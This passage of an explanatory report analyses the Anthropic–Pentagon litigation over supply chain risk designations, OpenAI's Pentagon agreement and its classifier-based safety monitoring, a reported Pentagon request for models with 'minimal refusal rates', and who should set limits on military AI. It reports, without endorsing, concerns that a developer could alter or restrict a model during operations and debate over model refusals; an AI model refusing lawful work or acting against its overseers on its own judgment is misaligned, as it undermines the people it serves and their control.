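On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The argument resembles Henderson's warning. The full court normally takes a case only if the panel's decision conflicts with an earlier one or the question is exceptionally important. Anthropic can argue both, since the due process ruling is in tension with *Hesai*.

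Two days later, in the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He thought the judges should have looked at legislative history, the hearings, reports and speeches that come before a law. He argued that these support a different view of the threats Congress had in mind in 2018.

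The events of the time support him. In the year before it passed the act, Congress had banned federal use of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and restricted equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Members worried about spying and sabotage by foreign governments, a very different problem from an American company arguing over its contract terms.

But Congress often responds to a particular danger with a broader law, and "any person" is a very broad phrase. Many judges also distrust legislative history. Frazier acknowledged that it does not settle a case, and he recalled Justice Elena Kagan comparing its use to adding icing to a cake that already has some. But he said Supreme Court justices of different outlooks have recently been willing to look beyond the text. Even so, the argument will probably appeal most to judges who already find the majority's definition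 too broad.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thought this one likely. Morse's article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, also published by Lawfare, cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the court's membership is also relevant. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, while Democratic presidents appointed most of the full court. A Republican president appointed Henderson, who dissented.

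The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's article appeared. The government may respond to such a petition only if the court asks it to, and the court does not normally grant one without asking for a response. It is unclear whether the court has asked for one here.

If the full court takes the case, it will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment and hear the arguments again. Canceling the judgment would not by itself let Claude back into the Pentagon's supply chain, because no court has suspended the Section 4713 designation. Anthropic would have to win the rehearing or persuade the full court to suspend the designation in the meantime. If the full court denies the petition, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

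## What the rulings mean for AI developers that limit government use

Neither court questioned that an AI developer may refuse to sell to the government, refuse a particular contract term and criticize the government's position in public. The rulings concern what officials may do in response, and together they leave a developer that keeps usage limits at risk of losing much more than one contract.

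### The government's options after a refusal

| Response | What it does | Developer's protection | What the two courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Keeps the developer out of one purchase | Ordinary bidding rules | Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier |
| Ending a contract | Stops existing work | Contract terms, and a ban on punishing speech | Lin left lawful termination open |
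| Suspension or debarment | Shuts the developer out of contracts across the government | Limited grounds, notice and a chance to answer | Neither court reviewed one |
| Section 3252 designation | Excludes the developer from national security systems at the Pentagon | Written findings, notice to Congress and, in Lin's view, usually advance notice for an American company | Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not justify one |
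| Section 4713 designation | Excludes the developer from an agency's technology purchases, including subcontracts | Notice beforehand, or afterwards if the need is urgent | The appeals court held that open restrictions can justify one |
| Defense Production Act order | Makes the developer supply its product | A few grounds for rejecting the order | Neither court ruled on its use |

The government needs little justification for declining to buy from a company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, a 1940 Supreme Court case, to show how freely the Pentagon may choose its contractors. Federal purchasing rules require agencies to accept a software maker's customary license terms, but only if those terms meet the agency's needs. The Pentagon can therefore put the any-lawful-use clause in its invitation to bid and turn down a developer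 that strikes it out.

The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, without accusing the supplier of anything. It then pays for the work done and some of the supplier's costs of stopping.

Suspension and debarment are more serious because they normally apply at every agency. An agency needs grounds such as fraud or a serious breach of an earlier contract, and it must notify the company and consider its response. A debarment generally lasts no more than three years. The rules forbid using either measure as punishment. Refusing a proposed contract term is not one of the listed grounds, although a catch-all provision covers other equally serious causes. Wolff and colleagues argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without following this process.

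A supply chain designation does not require past misconduct. Every agency can use Section 4713, so the appeals court's broad reading also affects developers that never deal with the Pentagon. The same 2018 act contains a stronger power, which Hegseth did not use. The secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can order the agencies they oversee to stop buying a product or to remove it. They must first consult an interagency council and give the supplier 30 days' notice. Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported use of any of these powers before Anthropic's case, in September 2025.

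The Defense Production Act would instead keep the developer working for the government. Under the regulations for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms. It would have had more trouble arguing that Claude without the limits was a different product, because the limits were only in the contract. That argument would have been much stronger if the Pentagon had demanded a retrained model. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court had to decide these questions.

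### How far each ruling binds other courts

Lin's ruling binds the government in its dealings with Anthropic, but other judges do not have to follow it. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent even in the same district. Another developer could cite Lin's reasoning to try to persuade its own judge. OpenAI and Google are headquartered in her federal district and could also sue there, but the case might go to one of her colleagues. Her reasoning would bind judges across the western states only if the Ninth Circuit adopted it.

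The September decision has much more force because later panels of the appeals court and district judges in Washington must follow it. Every challenge to a Section 4713 designation goes to that appeals court, so a developer in California or Texas cannot look for a court with a narrower view of the statute. The majority's reading will apply to all developers unless the full appeals court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

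The Washington decision does not revive the designation that Lin canceled. The government had told the appeals court on 3 September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). It made this argument to stop Anthropic from using Lin's ruling in Washington, but the argument also makes it harder to use the Washington decision against her reading of Section 3252.

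### Does the August ruling protect usage limits?

The August ruling protects what a developer says about its limits much more than the limits themselves. Suppose two developers refuse the any-lawful-use clause. One explains its reasons in interviews, and the other just returns the contract unsigned. The Pentagon may stop buying from both. If the president then bans both from every agency, the first developer can make the same retaliation claim as Anthropic. The second would have to rely on due process or procurement law, because it has said almost nothing that officials could be punishing.

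Lin also counted Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech, so a developer does not have to give interviews to get this protection. But the developer would still have to show that officials acted because of its explanation and not only because of its refusal.

Lin read Section 3252 as not covering open disputes over contract terms. That reading gives developers' limits some protection in themselves, and it would help developers equally whether or not they had spoken publicly about them.

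Section 4713 removes much of that protection. CCIA reported that the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow." Judge Henderson objected that any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" the Pentagon found unreasonable would then count as certain to manipulate its product. CCIA argued that the court turned a defense against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government purchasing.

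Developers may have a narrow argument based on the word "able". The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude, and a purely contractual restriction does not change how the software works. A developer could argue that it had promised never to train restrictions into its models. But every serious developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so few could say that their restrictions were purely contractual.

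In its brief, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF 2026) argued that the government was imposing unconstitutional conditions outside the contract in question, a theory that might protect more than speech about a contract. It cited a 2013 Supreme Court decision striking down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy against prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control a recipient's speech elsewhere. This is a good argument against Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, but it would do little for a developer that wants to limit how the Pentagon itself uses its AI.

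### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement covering the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Two of these limits closely resemble Anthropic's. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* described critics asking why the Pentagon would accept terms it had just rejected from Anthropic.

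The contract language explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes." The Decoder noted that Anthropic had rejected that wording. The contract bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but SQ Magazine reported that this applies only where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban them. OpenAI's weapons restriction therefore adds little to what the Pentagon already requires of itself, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even to weapons the directive allows.

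The terms on surveillance seem firmer. According to CDO Magazine, they prohibit domestic surveillance of US persons, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract to use the system.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers that flag prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part. The company does not install models on "edge devices," such as a drone's own computer, where they might control a weapon. In *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it criticized other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's,"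 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

OpenAI's argument had merit, because Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping its promises about Claude Gov. But a classifier examines individual requests and may have no information about the operation they belong to. A request to match names with phone locations could look the same whether the targets were foreign agents or American protesters. Keeping the model in the cloud is also an incomplete safeguard. A cloud model can send instructions to a weapon over a network, so the restriction mainly prevents it from controlling a weapon that has lost its connection.

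Amodei was much harsher in the memo to his staff that later leaked, dismissing the safety layer OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He thought the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had "held our red lines with integrity." He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost a customer to it. His doubts about the contract language are easier to support than his dismissal of the technical controls, which could stop some misuse.

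OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon's acceptance of this arrangement is hard to reconcile with Michael's fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. OpenAI runs safety software alongside its model and can update it, so it has more control over a working system than Anthropic had. Under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate," OpenAI seems to qualify at least as easily as Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that it trusts OpenAI to apply only limits they both accept. The designation would then depend mostly on the Pentagon's relationship with the developer, which can change.

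### A request for fewer refusals

The Pentagon also wanted to influence how OpenAI's models behaved. In September, Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a special version with "minimal refusal rates." His news site, The Intercept, had obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. According to a separate paper, OpenAI and the government had signed an expanded version of the contract on 6 February.

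OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording at the company's request. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were labeled as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

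If the final contract included the promise of minimal refusals, the Pentagon obtained more than the any-lawful-use clause. That clause stops a developer from forbidding a lawful use, but the model may still refuse to help. The promise would also affect how the developer trains the model.

If OpenAI's account is right, a developer could refuse a Pentagon term in private and keep its contract, which lends a little support to Lin's view that Anthropic's public criticism made the difference. But OpenAI had accepted the clause Hegseth cared about most, so its refusal mattered less to him than Anthropic's.

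### How far the any-lawful-use clause has spread

The clause is official Pentagon policy. Hegseth's January memorandum set a deadline, now passed, for adding it to every AI contract, and the published part of OpenAI's agreement contains it. Some contracts may still lack it, however, and the terms that Google and xAI accepted for classified work are harder to check.

The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages about the four companies' contracts, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that an OpenAI document was the only one that covered work on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

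The Pentagon has meanwhile relied on Anthropic's competitors for some of its most sensitive work. Court filings from June show that a government version of xAI's Grok was running in the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran. Maven supported strikes on 2,000 targets in one 96-hour period.

Hegseth's memorandum does not cover civilian agencies, which buy AI under their own contracts or through the General Services Administration. Lin's ruling would not stop those agencies from demanding the same clause. It also would not stop a developer from offering different terms to different agencies, as Anthropic did when it gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers.

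### Who should set the limits

Thayer, the government's only outside supporter in the Washington case, thinks a company should not become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." He believes the people most accountable to voters should set the terms of war.

The danger he describes would grow if developers adopted the same limits, because only a few companies make the most capable models. If all of them refused a particular use, the military might be unable to do something Congress had allowed. Commanders also need to know what their software will do. Lawfare, which found serious legal faults in the designation, accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

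Developers can reply that they know more than their customers about how their models fail. An aircraft engine maker can say that an engine is unsafe above a certain temperature without appearing to claim control over military decisions. Also, a refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no alternative, and the Pentagon said it had replaced Claude about seven months after the dispute became a ban.

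Developers are also more closely involved in military work than most software suppliers. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. People doing such work will naturally have opinions about its purpose. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, although their employers were competing for the same military business.

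Anthropic's technical expertise is a better argument for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. A developer can measure how often its model misidentifies a target. But Anthropic has no special authority on whether the government should combine legally purchased data about Americans, which is mostly a question of rights and politics. Like any seller, it may still decline to take part for moral reasons.

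The argument for elected control also has a weakness. Hegseth, not Congress, decided that every military AI contract must allow every lawful use, and he did so in a memorandum that his successor could withdraw.

Companies can drop their own limits just as easily. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon program that led to today's targeting system. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Google dropped that promise in February 2025 and five months later accepted one of the Pentagon's $200 million agreements. People who want lasting restrictions on military AI therefore have reason not to rely on companies alone.

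### Limits written by Congress

A statute would meet the main objections to both sides. Elected representatives would write it, and it would bind every supplier and every defense secretary until Congress changed it.

Congress has taken a lighter approach to autonomous weapons in some recent defense authorization acts, which help it follow the Pentagon's policy but leave the Pentagon to write it. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on these weapons. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

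On surveillance, lawmakers have come closer to addressing the gap that worried Amodei. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The bill regulated data purchases rather than AI, but without that data a model would have much less to analyze.

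A law on autonomous weapons would be harder to draft. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent weeks on exceptions for missile defense, and Congress would face the same problem with many more weapons. It could require a human decision before an attack on people but allow automatic defenses against missiles and drones. It would still have to specify how much a person must know about a target for their approval to count as a decision.

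A new law would also be difficult to enforce because much of this work is secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A new law would therefore need inspectors or regular reports to Congress. Developers might also help enforce it if their contracts let them see enough of how the military uses their models.

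If Congress banned a use that Anthropic wanted to restrict, the any-lawful-use clause would no longer permit it. A developer could then object to a breach of its contract without claiming any right to make military policy.
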